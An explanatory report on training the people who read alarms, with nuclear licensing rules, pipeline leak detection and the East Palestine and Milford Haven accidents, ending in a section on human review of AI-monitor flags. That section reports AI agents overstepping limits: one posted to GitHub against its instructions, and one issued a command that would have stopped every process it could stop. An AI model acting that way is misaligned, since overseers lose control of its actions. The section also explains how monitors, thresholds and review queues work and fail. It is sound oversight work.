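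Specialists have to question operators too. On the afternoon of the blackout, the regional grid coordinator MISO had trouble with its state estimator, a program that uses measurements from the grid to calculate the condition of the whole network. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that an analyst had turned off the program's automatic runs, which were set for every five minutes, while fixing a fault. The analyst then forgot to turn them back on and went to lunch. Colleagues discovered this at about 14:40, but the program still couldn't reach a valid solution.

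A MISO engineer correctly suspected that a power line was out of service, but at 15:09 an operator wrongly told the engineer that it was working. The engineer then spent about 20 minutes trying to make the calculation work on that assumption, until the operator called the neighbouring coordinator and learned that the line had failed. The program returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began. The model's failure to match the measurements was good evidence that some assumption was wrong. Asking the operator to verify the line's status at 15:09 could have saved most of those 20 minutes.

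The engineer's suspicion was useful because it was based on some knowledge of the grid. An analyst who knows only the software can report that a calculation failed, but can't tell which real event would make it fail. Analysts therefore need to learn how the process behaves in ordinary use and during a disturbance, such as the start-up of a pipeline or the loss of a power line. They would learn part of this by spending some shifts beside the operators. For the same reason, the NRC advises that technical advisors rotate with a crew.

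Specialists must also know the limits of their role, and keep to them when somebody is pressing for an answer. An analyst is qualified to say "The leak calculation isn't valid at the moment", but a tired operator may hear that as "There's no leak", which is a claim about the pipe rather than the tool. The analyst should state what the evidence can't rule out and leave the decision to the person responsible for the process. If a hospital or a power plant wants a specialist to be able to act alone, as the Cleveland technicians could when they called the emergency team, it should put that authority in writing and train people to use it.

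Specialists and frontline staff should practise together, because they can still misunderstand each other even when each group passes its own test. The NRC suggests that challenging simulator scenarios might put crew members in unfamiliar roles, remove the usual alarms or require extensive coordination with people outside the control room. An exercise could also have the specialist give a confident but mistaken reading, without warning the operators. Bahner's students learned to check a machine that could be wrong, and operators may learn to check a colleague in a similar way, though an employer would have to test this on its own staff.

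## Who must be trained, and whom the rules leave out

US nuclear law requires more people to train than to hold a licence. Reactor operators must show an examiner that they can run the plant, including reading its alarms and instruments, and keep passing tests for as long as they do the job. The engineer who advises them must also train, but the plant largely decides which outputs the engineer must be able to read and how to test that ability. Pipeline law also leaves some of these decisions to the company.

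### Testing the people at the controls

Under US federal regulations (eCFR, *Subpart F—Licenses*), a reactor operator's licence is valid at one plant, and only for the controls it names. It expires after six years, or earlier if the operator leaves the company. Limiting the licence to one plant makes sense for alarm reading, because much of the skill is knowing that plant's tags, sensors and response times.

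The eCFR's *§ 55.45 Operating tests* lists 13 items, and each test covers a representative sample of them. The sample doesn't have to include alarm signals or instrument readings, so a candidate could in principle get a licence without being tested directly on either. This probably matters little on a simulator, since most serious faults set off alarms that the candidate has to deal with. Examiners also draw on the plant's reports of past events, so they can build a test around an alarm that somebody once misread.

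Under the eCFR's *§ 55.40 Implementation*, the NRC must prepare and evaluate these examinations using a single set of published criteria, in the version in effect six months before the examination date. Candidates at different plants therefore face a similar standard.

Licensed operators then requalify, which includes an "annual" operating test. The NRC interprets "annual" as at least once every calendar year, so an operator could comply by taking the test in January of one year and December of the next, 23 months apart.

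Requalification under the default programme in the eCFR also requires operators to practise 12 operations and faults every year and another 15 every two years, where these apply to the plant's design. The yearly group includes a loss of coolant, with practice in working out how fast it is leaking. The two-year group includes failures of the nuclear instruments and of automatic controls that affect the reaction. Operators may therefore practise a real leak twice as often as a false reading. False readings may need just as much practice, since the students in Bahner's experiment who had learned to look for missed alarms still accepted a wrong diagnosis. A plant can replace this schedule with its own if the NRC approves a programme based on an analysis of the job.

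### Staff who must train but need no licence

The NRC's *§ 50.120 Training and qualification of nuclear power plant personnel* covers nine categories of staff: non-licensed operators, shift supervisors, shift technical advisors, instrument and control technicians, electrical maintenance staff, mechanical maintenance staff, radiological protection technicians, chemistry technicians and engineering support staff. A new plant must have a training programme for them in place 18 months before it loads fuel. Managers must review the programme periodically and keep records for inspectors.

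The rule requires the plant to base training on an analysis of each job, so an advisor learns to interpret a trend only if the plant's analysis includes this in the job. The rule doesn't mention reading alarms, set a pass mark or specify how often a person must be retested.

| Reader | Is reading outputs a named skill? | Test | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor operator or senior operator | Yes, in the rule on operating tests | Written examination and operating test | Two years for the written examination, every calendar year for the operating test |
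| Senior operator who is also the technical advisor | Yes, through the operator's licence | The licence tests, and the plant's own for the advisor's role | As above for the licence, set by the plant for the advisor's role |
| Separate technical advisor, instrument technician or support engineer | Only if the plant's job analysis includes it | The plant's own | Set by the plant |

Whether the crew's engineering expert has to pass a licence test therefore depends partly on how the plant staffs its shifts. A senior operator who fills the advisor's role has already passed one. A plant may test a separate advisor just as hard, but § 50.120 doesn't require that person to have a licence.

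The list also doesn't name the computer staff who keep the alarm system running. A plant could count them as instrument technicians or engineering support, and a careful job analysis would then include telling the control room when alarms stop working among their tasks. FirstEnergy's computer staff effectively had that task in 2003, and there is no sign that they did it.

A rule can also cover people by what others rely on them to do. The NRC's *76.95 Training*, written for gaseous diffusion plants that enrich uranium, applies to anyone relied on to operate, maintain or modify the plant safely. It could cover a programmer who changes the alarm software, whatever their job title, but it's less clear that it would cover an analyst who only gives advice.

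### Five steps, applied to a leak alarm

Both nuclear rules require the systems approach to training. Its legal definition, reproduced by FindLaw, has five steps: analysis, objectives, training, testing and revision.

The NRC's *Training Review Criteria and Procedures*, a draft published for comment in July 2026, is nonbinding guidance on how the agency's staff should judge each step. Suppose a pipeline company used the same method to teach people to decide whether a leak alarm is valid, and that, as at Enbridge, an analyst interprets the alarm and a controller decides what to do.

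The company should first ask whether training is the right solution. The NRC wants the analysis to rule out other causes of poor performance, such as faulty equipment, inadequate procedures and workers' attitudes. If controllers ignore leak alarms because one flow meter keeps drifting, the company should repair the meter.

Job holders, supervisors, subject experts and training staff should then list the job's tasks together, because even an expert working alone will usually miss something. Each task needs one verb, one object, a clear beginning and end, and a result that somebody else can observe. For example, the task "validate a leak alarm" begins when the alarm appears and ends when the person reports that the leak is real, that the alarm is false or that the evidence is inconclusive. "Be aware of leaks" doesn't qualify as a task, since nobody could tell when a trainee had done it.

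Analysts and controllers need separate lists. The analyst's list would include checking whether the leak calculation still applies, and the controller's would include questioning the analyst's answer. With a single list, the company might train the controller to repeat the analyst's work and train nobody to challenge it.

The company then selects the tasks that need formal training, traditionally by rating each task for difficulty, importance and frequency. In the NRC's example, each scale runs from 1 to 5. A frequency of 1 means less than once a year, and 4 means once every week or two.

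The frequency rating can mislead people who write courses about alarms. If a leak alarm sounds every ten days, "validate a leak alarm" scores 4, and the company may conclude that controllers get plenty of practice at work. But if nearly all of those alarms are false, controllers are almost entirely practising how to dismiss them, and "recognise a real leak" would score 1. The company should rate the two tasks separately, and would probably find that recognising a real leak needs both initial training and regular refreshers.

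For each selected task, the company records the starting conditions, the standard of performance, the critical steps, the tools, the knowledge needed and any points where the task can branch. The response to a leak alarm, for example, branches on whether the flow is steady, because the leak calculation may not be valid if it isn't. Another branch covers what to do if time runs out before anyone knows whether there is a leak.

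#### Objectives and lessons

A learning objective states an action, the conditions under which the trainee performs it and a standard for judging it. One for the analyst might read: "Given a leak alarm during a pump start, with flow readings and pressure trends, determine within ten minutes whether the evidence rules out a leak, following the procedure." The time limit should be based on how long the decision can safely be delayed, rather than on the length of a lesson.

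Smaller objectives support the main one. The analyst has to explain what measurements go into the leak calculation before learning to recognise when the calculation has failed. In a similar example from the NRC, trainees can't understand how a controller responds to bad inputs until they know what its inputs are.

Lessons have to teach trainees to do what the objective requires. According to the NRC draft, material that covers only a system's purpose and general function can't support an objective that requires trainees to analyse a fault in it. So a slide explaining that the software detects leaks by comparing flows wouldn't be enough. Trainees also need to work through examples where the comparison gives the wrong answer.

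Instructors also need detailed material. The NRC does not accept a lesson plan that contains only a diagram and the instruction to "review situations with trainees", because each instructor would then teach something different. A guide for a simulator session should set out the signs the trainee ought to notice, the correct response, how to judge the trainee's performance and what feedback to give. For the leak alarm, the guide could specify that the trainee must check the pressure trend before calling the alarm false.

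#### Testing the trainee

The test has to be at the same level as the objective. The NRC's example of a mismatch pairs the objective "Describe the pump interlocks" (devices that prevent an action in unsafe conditions) with a question about what state a pump will be in 30 minutes after a loss-of-coolant accident that followed a power failure. Answering that question requires analysis, which goes beyond the description required by the objective.

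For people who read alarms, the opposite mismatch is more dangerous. An analyst can describe a leak detector perfectly and still misjudge its output. If the test covers only the description, the company won't discover this weakness until there is a leak.

The NRC accepts 80% as the minimum passing score for written examinations, and a plant that wants a lower one has to justify it. But a single percentage would be a poor measure of how well trainees judge leak alarms. Suppose a test contains 50 alarms and only one is a real leak, roughly the proportion in the earlier example of a monitor with many false alarms. A trainee who calls every alarm false scores 98% and misses the only leak.

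Using equal numbers of real and false alarms solves this problem but makes it easier to pass by guessing. In a test of ten alarms, a person who tosses a coin for each has about a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight right. With 20 alarms, the chance of reaching 80% falls to about 0.6%. The company could use a longer test and set separate standards for real leaks and false alarms. It should also accept "I can't rule out a leak" as a correct answer when the evidence is unclear, as long as the trainee then takes the safe action.

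Each trainee should take the test individually. Under the NRC draft, a laboratory exercise can't count as an evaluation if trainees are told to do it as a group, though control-room crews may also have joint exercises. Individual testing matters when an analyst and a controller work together, because a strong analyst can get the pair through a joint test even if the controller has no idea what the alarm means.

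A qualified person who fails a test in continuing training should stop doing any work related to the failed task. They then review what they missed and take a test with new questions. This could leave a small company with nobody to interpret leak alarms that night, so it would need a second trained analyst before testing the first.

#### Checking performance at work

The NRC suggests reviewing, 6 to 12 months after the course, how well people use their training. The company can interview them, watch them work, ask their managers and look at how many pass requalification. Trainers should also examine any test question that more than half of the trainees got wrong, in case the course didn't cover the material or the question was flawed.

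These methods work well for common tasks, but after 12 months most trainees may still not have seen a real leak. Their managers would rate how they handle false alarms, and might give the best ratings to people who dismiss alarms quickly. An unannounced leak on the simulator would give better evidence.

The company also has to return to the analysis when its equipment changes. If a new version of the leak software uses an extra pressure sensor, the old course may teach trainees to look for failures that no longer happen and leave out new ones. The same applies if the company moves an analyst's work to a control-room screen, because the controller then has a new task.

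### How inspectors judge a programme

Under the draft, inspectors give each part of a programme a 1 or a 0. They check whether the required documents exist and then whether the content is adequate. A plant can have a complete record of its job analysis and still get a 0 if it wrongly marked a necessary task as not needing training.

An inspector can also follow one task through the whole programme, a method the NRC calls a vertical slice. For the leak alarm, the inspector would compare the task analysis with the objectives, the objectives with the lessons and tests, and the test results with performance at work. The inspector would quickly notice if the course listed "validate a leak alarm" as a task but tested only definitions.

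The NRC's draft advice will probably influence new reactors more than those already running. Large light-water reactors, the common type in the United States, can meet the training rules through accreditation by a board of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. The NRC may inspect their programmes in response to a performance problem, and it says the draft isn't meant to make existing accredited programmes carry out more job analysis.

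### Fewer hands on the controls

Automation makes it harder to list an operator's tasks, because more of the work is supervising systems and less of it is visible. The NRC warns that a list based on the traditional definition of a task may leave out necessary knowledge and skills. It suggests adding tasks such as "Interpret the output from the ____ system" for equipment that operators watch but don't normally control. It also recommends against copying task lists from older reactors.

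Automation could also reduce how many people need a licence. In the draft's example of a traditional control room, both operators need one. In its example of a more automated reactor, the second operator does only work that doesn't require a licence, such as starting cooling-water pumps. These examples aren't staffing rules, but if a plant adopted the second arrangement, one of the two people reading its screens would take the plant's own tests instead of the licensing examination.

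The Code of Federal Regulations now requires plants under Part 53, a new voluntary route to a reactor licence, to train people who provide engineering expertise to staff on shift, a group that could otherwise be missed. The category depends on what the person does, so it should include an engineer who gives that advice by phone. The NRC published Part 53 as a final rule on 30 March 2026, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

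The rules on operators' licences are under revision too. In a February 2026 presentation, *The Future of Operator Licensing*, the NRC said it expected to publish a proposal in April. By 1 September the Nuclear Innovation Alliance was listing 14 September for the proposal and 31 March 2027 for the final rule. The current tests may therefore change. The most important part to follow is the list of 13 items, because it lets examiners test alarm reading.

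### Qualifications without a defined test

Pipeline rules allow tabletop exercises instead of a simulator, and these exercises can teach controllers to reason about a leak alarm. But the trainer usually announces the alarm and hands over the relevant readings, so the exercise can't test whether a controller would notice the alarm among 30 others or know which trend to open. A company that relies on tabletop exercises could at least hand out the full event log and let controllers find the evidence themselves.

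Pipeline companies must define qualifications for anyone who can overrule a controller. This is useful because an unqualified supervisor can overrule a controller who has read the system correctly. But one company could comply by testing supervisors on a set of leak alarms under time pressure, while another could comply by requiring only ten years' experience, without finding out whether its supervisors can read an alarm.

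In nuclear plants, the people with authority over the controls take the most closely defined tests. Advisors and technicians can influence the same decisions, but their tests depend on how well the plant has analysed their jobs. Without waiting for a new rule, a plant can close much of this gap by giving advisors the same alarm exercises as operators and marking them to the same standard. If an advisor fails, the operators need to know before they next ask for advice.

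## What training cannot fix: alarm load, staffing and authority

An employer can train and test everyone who reads its alarms and still leave them without the time, information or authority to act. All three were in short supply on the evening of 3 February 2023, when a freight train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio. More training would probably not have prevented the accident.

### A hot bearing at East Palestine

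The Norfolk Southern train had 149 freight cars, 20 of them tank cars carrying hazardous materials. A wheel bearing on the 23rd car overheated and failed, and 38 cars derailed. Three tank cars broke open, a fire started, and about 2,100 residents had to leave their homes for five days. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail safety regulator, published its findings in July 2024.

Railways look for hot bearings with hot box detectors, infrared sensors beside the track that measure how much warmer each bearing is than the air. A healthy bearing is usually 20°F to 25°F warmer. On Norfolk Southern's system, a reading above 200°F raised an alert, often called a critical alert, that went by radio to the train crew and electronically to a remote desk. Non-critical alerts covered readings above 170°F, bearings much hotter than the one at the other end of the axle, and temperatures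 that were climbing or had suddenly jumped. These went only to the desk, so the crew heard of one only if somebody called them.

One analyst staffed the desk on each 12-hour shift, working from home and covering the entire railway. Like the hospital technicians who watch heart monitors, the analyst had to decide from a distance whether to disturb the people on site.

| Time (p.m.) | Place | Bearing temperature above the air | Who knew |
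|---|---|---|---|
| 7:47 | Sebring | 38°F | No alert |
| 8:13 | Salem | 103°F, while a security camera recorded fire and sparks | Non-critical alert to the desk, which the analyst didn't notice |
| 8:46 | New Waterford | No detector, but a security camera recorded the bearing glowing | Nobody at the railway |
| 8:52 | East Palestine | 253°F | Critical alert to the desk and, at 8:53:19, to the crew |
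| 8:54:23 | East Palestine | Train derails | |

The crew therefore had 64 seconds between the alarm and the derailment, and the engineer was already braking for a red signal. Training could not have given them more time. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded from cab video and sound that the crew were alert and responded appropriately (NTSB, 2024).

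### What training could have changed for the analyst

The analyst had about 40 minutes between the two alerts, long enough to call the crew. But three other trains had critical alerts at the time of the Salem reading, and the analyst told FRA investigators that those alerts had taken all their attention. Training in how to interpret bearing temperatures doesn't help if the analyst never sees the alert. Training analysts to check the whole list every few minutes might have helped, but an analyst with three critical alerts open has good reason to leave the non-critical ones until later.

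A well-trained analyst who had seen the alert would have been suspicious. The previous nine detectors had recorded the bearing at 21°F to 44°F above the air temperature, and it had then risen by 65°F between one detector and the next. But under the procedures, the analyst had to monitor the bearing, talk to the crew and email the railway's operations centre, all without a deadline. The procedures also didn't specify what the operations centre should do with the email. The train had to stop for inspection only after a different alert, which required high readings from several detectors, and the next detector was 19 miles away.

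PBS's *Norfolk Southern botched call to blow open vinyl chloride tanks* reported that under the railway's rules a single high reading would have led to no action. According to FRA's more precise account, the analyst had to contact the crew, but nobody had to stop the train. A confident analyst could still have asked the crew to stop and look. It's hard to know whether they would have agreed, because no rule supported the request and the reading was well below the critical limit.

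That reading was probably too low. According to Fortune (2024), NTSB investigators said the Salem detector didn't get an accurate temperature. But FRA watched calibration tests on the last three detectors, found them working as intended and concluded that the equipment hadn't contributed to the accident. Both findings could be right, because a detector can pass its calibration test and still understate the heat of a bearing that is on fire. Training could have taught analysts to treat a sudden jump as a sign that the true temperature might be higher still. It couldn't have shown the analyst the fire, because the cameras belonged to other people and the railway had no access to them.

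### What the agencies concluded

FRA named the overheated bearing as the probable cause and said that the desk's procedures and staffing "may have been contributing factors". FRA (2024) called the staffing "inadequate" when it announced these findings. The safety issues NTSB listed for the accident included the failure of trackside monitoring to diagnose the bearing in time.

FRA thinks the crew might have found the faulty bearing if they had been required to stop and inspect the train after the Salem alert. That requirement would also stop trains with healthy bearings. A railway could use its own inspection records to estimate how often that would happen, and decide in advance whether the alert justifies a stop.

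Federal law didn't require the detectors. Roll Call's *NTSB says bad sensor, poor response worsened East Palestine wreck* (2024) explains that railways install them voluntarily and choose their own alarm thresholds. NTSB recommended that FRA set standards for the detectors and rules for how railways respond to their warnings.

The analyst on the night of the accident had no formal lunch or bathroom breaks and would run to get food, so even an ordinary shift had gaps when nobody was watching. By June 2024, Norfolk Southern had two people on duty at the desk and was aiming for three, according to PBS.

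In principle, a second analyst greatly reduces the time when nobody is free to take a new alert. Suppose critical alerts arrive at random, at an average of two an hour, and each takes about ten minutes to handle. A lone analyst is then busy a third of the time. If two analysts share the work and handling times vary randomly, both are busy at once only about 5% of the time (1/21).

But alerts can arrive together, and with three critical ones open at once, a second analyst might well have been busy too. The railway could instead make one person responsible for the non-critical alerts, or have the software pass an unanswered alert to somebody else after a few minutes. In February 2023 it had no procedure for passing on an alert that the analyst didn't answer.

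### How many alarms a person can handle

Process industries have benchmarks for alarm load, the number of alarms a person receives in a given time. The main ones, from EEMUA 191, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, largely agree. According to Stauffer's *Make some Alarming Moves*, ISA-18.2 treats an average of one alarm per 10 minutes as very likely to be acceptable and two as the most a person can manage. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering puts the start of an alarm flood at more than 10 new alarms in 10 minutes. People may briefly keep up with 10 in 10 minutes, but only if the alarms are simple.

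Foord, in *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing to achieve the expected risk reduction*, quotes EEMUA 191 as allowing fewer than five high-priority alarms a shift. Johnsen and Park take a much looser figure, six an hour, from the same guideline. Their figure matches the guideline's target for alarms of all priorities together.

In *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, Schliemann-Haug (2024) describes a passenger ship's voyage from Menorca to Mallorca, which took 15 hours and 49 minutes in calm seas and good visibility. His team at Lloyd's Register, which sets technical standards for ships, recorded every alarm on the bridge. The bridge had 352 alarms and the engine control room had 728. The table shows the average time available for each alarm at these rates.

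| Situation | Alarms | Time per alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, very likely acceptable | 6 an hour | 10 minutes |
| Benchmark, maximum manageable | 12 an hour | 5 minutes |
| Ship's bridge, whole voyage | 22 an hour | 2 minutes 42 seconds |
| Ship's engine control room, whole voyage | 46 an hour | 1 minute 18 seconds |
| Ship's bridge, peak rate | 56 an hour | 64 seconds |
| Start of an alarm flood | 60 an hour | 1 minute |
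| Ship's engine control room, peak rate | 111 an hour | 32 seconds |

Even these times are generous, because they leave out the officer's other work on the bridge, such as steering clear of other ships. The comparison isn't exact, since the benchmarks were written for process plants and use at least 30 days of data, whereas this was one voyage that included the preparations for departure. But the ship was less than three years old and complied with the international standard for managing bridge alerts, so old equipment doesn't explain its alarm load. On some of the other ships in the study, the engine-room records contained so many alarms and events that attempts to extract them crashed the server.

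A plant with a low average alarm rate can still have alarm floods. A plant with 144 alarms a day meets the benchmark of six an hour even if 100 of them arrive in the same 10 minutes. IEC 62682 (2014) therefore also recommends that a plant have no more than 10 alarms in any 10-minute period and be in flood no more than about 1% of the time, or 14 minutes a day.

Many plants miss these targets. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) covers 37 operator consoles in refining and petrochemicals. In normal operation, about a third kept to one alarm per 10 minutes, and another quarter had between one and two. The remaining 40% or so were already above the manageable rate. These figures are two decades old, but they show that the target was achievable with the equipment of the time.

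Alarm priorities should help people choose which alarm to answer, but only if few alarms are high priority. The benchmark is about 80% of alarms at low priority, 15% at medium and 5% at high. Foord describes a Mediterranean gas platform with 6,000 alarms, 3,000 of them in the top category. Operators there said they couldn't tell from the priorities which alarm to answer first. Better training in what the categories mean wouldn't have helped, because half the alarms would still have had the same top priority.

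People who receive too many alarms acknowledge them without acting. In a 20-minute sample that Stauffer describes, operators acknowledged all eight new alarms, acted on two and ignored another 12 that were already showing. The sample is very small, and the operators may have been right to ignore the rest. But a manager who looked only at the acknowledgements would think the operators had dealt with everything.

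### The refinery at Milford Haven

An excessive number of alarms contributed to the explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's safety regulator, HSE, says the alarms made the operators' response less effective. The control system showed a control valve as open when it was shut, and the screens didn't give an overview of the process. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

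Operators can learn to doubt a valve indication and check it against the flow and the tank levels. At Milford Haven, they would have had to collect that evidence from several screens while alarms kept arriving. The decision to keep running is a better target for training. A crew that can no longer read its alarms doesn't know what state the plant is in and has good reason to shut it down. Operators can practise recognising that point on a simulator.

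Few operators seem to get practice in handling too many alarms. Foord writes that organisations, when asked, almost always say they have high alarm rates but don't train operators for them. This is one consultant's experience, not a survey, but adding such an exercise to an existing course would cost little.

Operators must also believe that they are allowed to shut down the plant, because an operator who knows exactly when to do so may still not dare to. Foord reproduces a story that Bransby and Jenkins invented for HSE in 1997, based partly on a real incident they had observed. An operator facing more than 30 alarms a minute struggles to keep the plant running because each hour of lost production costs £20,000 and his boss is always complaining about avoidable losses. When he opens the alarm list, he misses a high-level alarm in the middle of the fifth page, and escaping gas explodes.

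### Redesign or training

Many alarm specialists would redesign the system first. Foord argues that the causes of these failures are well known and that many would cost very little to fix during design. The usual method is rationalisation, in which a team reviews every proposed alarm. EEMUA 191 requires each alarm to have a purpose, a defined response and enough time to carry it out. Without such a review, alarms tend to multiply. Schliemann-Haug points out that adding an alarm is cheaper and easier than finding out whether it improves safety.

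Redesign also helps everyone who uses the system, including new operators who haven't finished the course, and its benefits don't fade as people forget their training. But it needs upkeep, because new equipment may add alarms. Chemical Engineering suggests that a plant that exceeds its alarm target should identify the problems causing the excess. If one faulty sensor causes half the alarms, replacing it will help more than any course.

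The defined response to an alarm can itself be wrong. In the first Channel Tunnel fire, the operator's first step was to check that the alarm wasn't false. According to Foord, this contributed to a significant delay before the train driver learned of the fire. Foord adds that there were too few operators to carry out every step in time because the company had set staffing for normal operation. Better training in that procedure would not have prevented the delay. The official report recommended removing the step and improving the alarm system and staffing.

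The argument for trained judgement, which goes back to Bainbridge's point about written procedures, is that a rationalisation team can't define a response to a fault that nobody has foreseen. Fewer alarms don't guarantee safety. Before the Buncefield explosion, the tank's level gauge was known to be faulty and a replacement high-level trip had been left in its test position, so the operators had no working alarm to warn them that the tank was about to overflow.

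The East Palestine derailment also shows the risk of demoting alarms to a lower category. Foord admires nuclear submarines, which have only about 30 alarms and treat thousands of other deviations as warnings. That keeps the important signals visible as long as the designers have sorted them correctly. Norfolk Southern's system put the Salem reading in a lower category, which the crew never heard. Somebody still has to read the signals in that category and know enough to notice when one is more serious than its label.

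Under IEC 61511, an international safety standard for process plants, a company may count an alarm as protection against an accident only if it has documented the response, shown that the operator has enough time to respond, and trained the operator, with refreshers. Peter Brown, who chairs the 61508 Association, explains these requirements in Schliemann-Haug's report. The alarm must also be independent of whatever could start the accident, so a sensor whose failure would cause the problem can't also provide the warning.

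Even then, the company must normally assume that the alarm and its reader together will fail at least one time in ten, so it can claim only that the alarm makes the accident up to ten times less likely. The equivalent standard for industrial machinery allows no such claim for alarms, because machine operators so often ignore them.

The results with coloured alarms in the formaldehyde plant favour redesign, and Bahner's results with missed alarms favour training. Neither experiment compared the benefits of the two, so neither shows which an employer should pay for first. The choice depends on why the employer's own staff fail to read the outputs correctly.

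### A test for telling the cases apart

After any failure, an employer can ask whether a fully trained person would have acted correctly with the same time, information and authority. If so, training is a good remedy. If not, the employer has to change whatever would have prevented that.

| Reader | What was available | Would full training have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Train crew at East Palestine | A clear alarm and control of the train, but only 64 seconds | No |
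| Analyst at East Palestine | About 40 minutes, but three other alerts, a low reading and no rule requiring a stop | Probably not |
| Operators at Milford Haven | Too many alarms, no overview and a wrong valve indication | Perhaps for deciding to shut down, but probably not for finding the fault |
| Operators in the first Channel Tunnel fire | Too few people and an instruction to check for a false alarm first | No, if they followed the instruction |
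| Operators before the second fire at H. B. Robinson | About four hours, an alarm showing a transformer fault and specialists to consult | Probably |

Hindsight biases people towards concluding that better training would have changed the outcome. A fairer test is to replay the event on a simulator, at its original speed and with all the other alarms, to well-trained people who don't know how it ended. The employer should decide beforehand what counts as fully trained, such as having passed the latest requalification test. Otherwise, anyone who wants to blame the person reading the output can say that a better-trained person would have coped.

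Five people are enough to detect a severe problem. If all five fail, the employer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 45% of similar readers would succeed, and another course on the same material is unlikely to help. If all five succeed, the original reader may not have learned something that the five had. But volunteers on a simulator expect trouble, so their success is weaker evidence than their failure, unless the employer mixes the event in with several uneventful sessions.

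When most people fail the replay, the employer can repeat it with new participants, changing one condition at a time. If they succeed once a colleague takes over the other alerts, the desk needs more staff or fewer alarms. If they succeed with an accurate temperature reading or a better overview screen, operators need better information. If they identify the danger but don't stop the process, the employer should ask why. They may not know they are allowed to stop it, in which case a written rule and a manager who supports it will help more than another lesson on reading alarms.

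Preventing some failures will take more than one change. If Norfolk Southern had added a second analyst and required trains to stop when an analyst suspected a faulty bearing, the analysts would still have had to recognise that a 65°F jump was suspicious. Training would then have been well worth paying for, because an analyst who recognised the danger could have acted on it.

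## People who review the outputs of AI monitors

AI agents are language models that run commands, edit files and use the internet with little supervision. Their developers can't read everything the agents do, so they use an AI monitor, often another language model, to flag suspicious behaviour for a person to review. These reviewers need most of the skills of someone who reads event logs in a control room. They also have to work out what happened without relying on the agent's explanation.

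### From the agent's log to a verdict

An agent's log, often called a transcript, lists each command and its result, usually with the reasoning the model wrote before acting. To judge a command, a reviewer has to know what it does and whether the agent had permission to run it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model working on a public benchmark whose rules call for posting results on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model's instructions were to post only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it posted to GitHub. A reviewer who had read only the benchmark's rules would have thought the post was correct.

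Reviewers also have to read the steps together. OpenAI found that each step of a long run could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the outcome. The same can be true of requests from people who misuse a model. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of a report by the AI developer Anthropic, the company caught several attacks through compromised customer accounts only by examining many requests over time. The blogger notes that security teams keep old records for this reason. People who triage alerts (sort them by urgency) need those records too, because a flagged request may look harmless by itself.

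The monitor gives the reviewer a score and often a written reason. The reviewer should know whether the monitor read the whole log or only part of it. The reviewer can't treat a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of harm unless somebody has checked past scores against what happened. If the written reason is that the agent deleted another user's files, the reviewer has to find the command and confirm whose files they were.

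Runs that score above a threshold go into a queue as flags. Reviewers need to know how strict the threshold is, because it affects how many of their flags will be true. They also need to know whether a flagged run is still going, because every minute in the queue may matter if it is. Once a run has finished, reviewers can only limit the consequences.

A review queue may be empty because flags aren't reaching it. From May 2025 to April 2026, one setting turned off Anthropic's biological-weapons filters for the contractors who rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the same setting also stopped the system from recording flags, so none reached a reviewer. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts it had kept. It flagged 62 that weren't part of deliberate testing, and the company found no worrying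 misuse in them, according to ai.rud.is. FirstEnergy's operators had made the same mistake in 2003, when they trusted an empty alarm list. A developer can guard against this mistake by sending a known harmful example through the system every day and checking that it reaches the queue.

The reviewer then gives a verdict, and "I can't tell" should be one of the options. Severity is harder to judge. When OpenAI replayed some past incidents with new safeguards, the safeguards missed a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. The command timed out before it took effect, and OpenAI classed the incident as low-severity. That rating is reasonable if severity means the damage done, but if it means what the agent might do next time, the timeout was luck and shouldn't affect the rating. Without a written definition of severity, two careful reviewers could rate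 the same log differently.

Finally, the reviewer has to know who can act on the verdict. OpenAI's monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who examines the session and may let the model continue if the alarm was false. The user knows the task best but also wants it finished, like the refinery staff at Milford Haven who kept a failing unit running. Someone with no stake in the task could read a sample of the alarms that users dismiss.

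### Two thousand flags a day

Suppose a developer's agents carry out 200,000 runs a day and 20 of them are harmful. The monitor flags 90% of the harmful runs and 1% of the safe ones.

| | Harmful | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 1,999.8 | 2,017.8 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 197,980.2 | 197,982.2 |
| Total | 20 | 199,980 | 200,000 |

About 0.9% of the flags are true. Reading all 2,018 flags at ten minutes each takes 336 hours, or an eight-hour day without breaks for 42 people.

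If these reviewers recognise 70% of the harmful runs that reach them, they catch 12.6 a day. If training raises that to 90%, they catch 16.2. Improving the monitor's sensitivity would help less, because even if it flagged all 20 harmful runs, reviewers who recognised 70% of them would catch only 14. If two people read every flag and either could escalate a run, they would catch 16.4, assuming their errors were independent. But this would take 84 people, who would also escalate more safe runs by mistake.

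The 70% and 90% are assumptions. The trials with nurses, airport screeners, students and doctors didn't test people who read agents' logs, so a developer can't use them to predict how much its own reviewers would improve. The calculation shows only that an improvement of that size would be worth a lot.

Mistakes about safe runs also matter. If reviewers wrongly confirm 5% of the false flags, they escalate about 100 safe runs a day along with the 16 harmful ones. The people who receive these reports may then start to ignore them. The developer should test reviewers for both kinds of error.

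Lowering the monitor's threshold could lead reviewers to catch fewer harmful runs. Suppose the change raises the monitor's sensitivity to 95% and its false-positive rate to 2%. It now flags 19 harmful runs, one more than before, but the queue doubles to about 4,000, so the same 42 reviewers have five minutes for each flag. If the rush cuts the share of flagged harmful runs they recognise from 90% to less than about 85%, they catch fewer than they did with the higher threshold.

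The developer could instead pause every flagged run before anyone reads it. By the earlier formula for acting on an alarm, this is worthwhile if a missed harmful run is more than about 111 times as bad as a needless pause. Pausing about 1% of runs may cause little disruption, and it gives reviewers the time that the train crew at East Palestine didn't have. It requires a monitor that checks runs as they happen and enough reviewers to keep paused work from piling up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar arrangement for training, in which some high-risk environments stay paused until people can review them.

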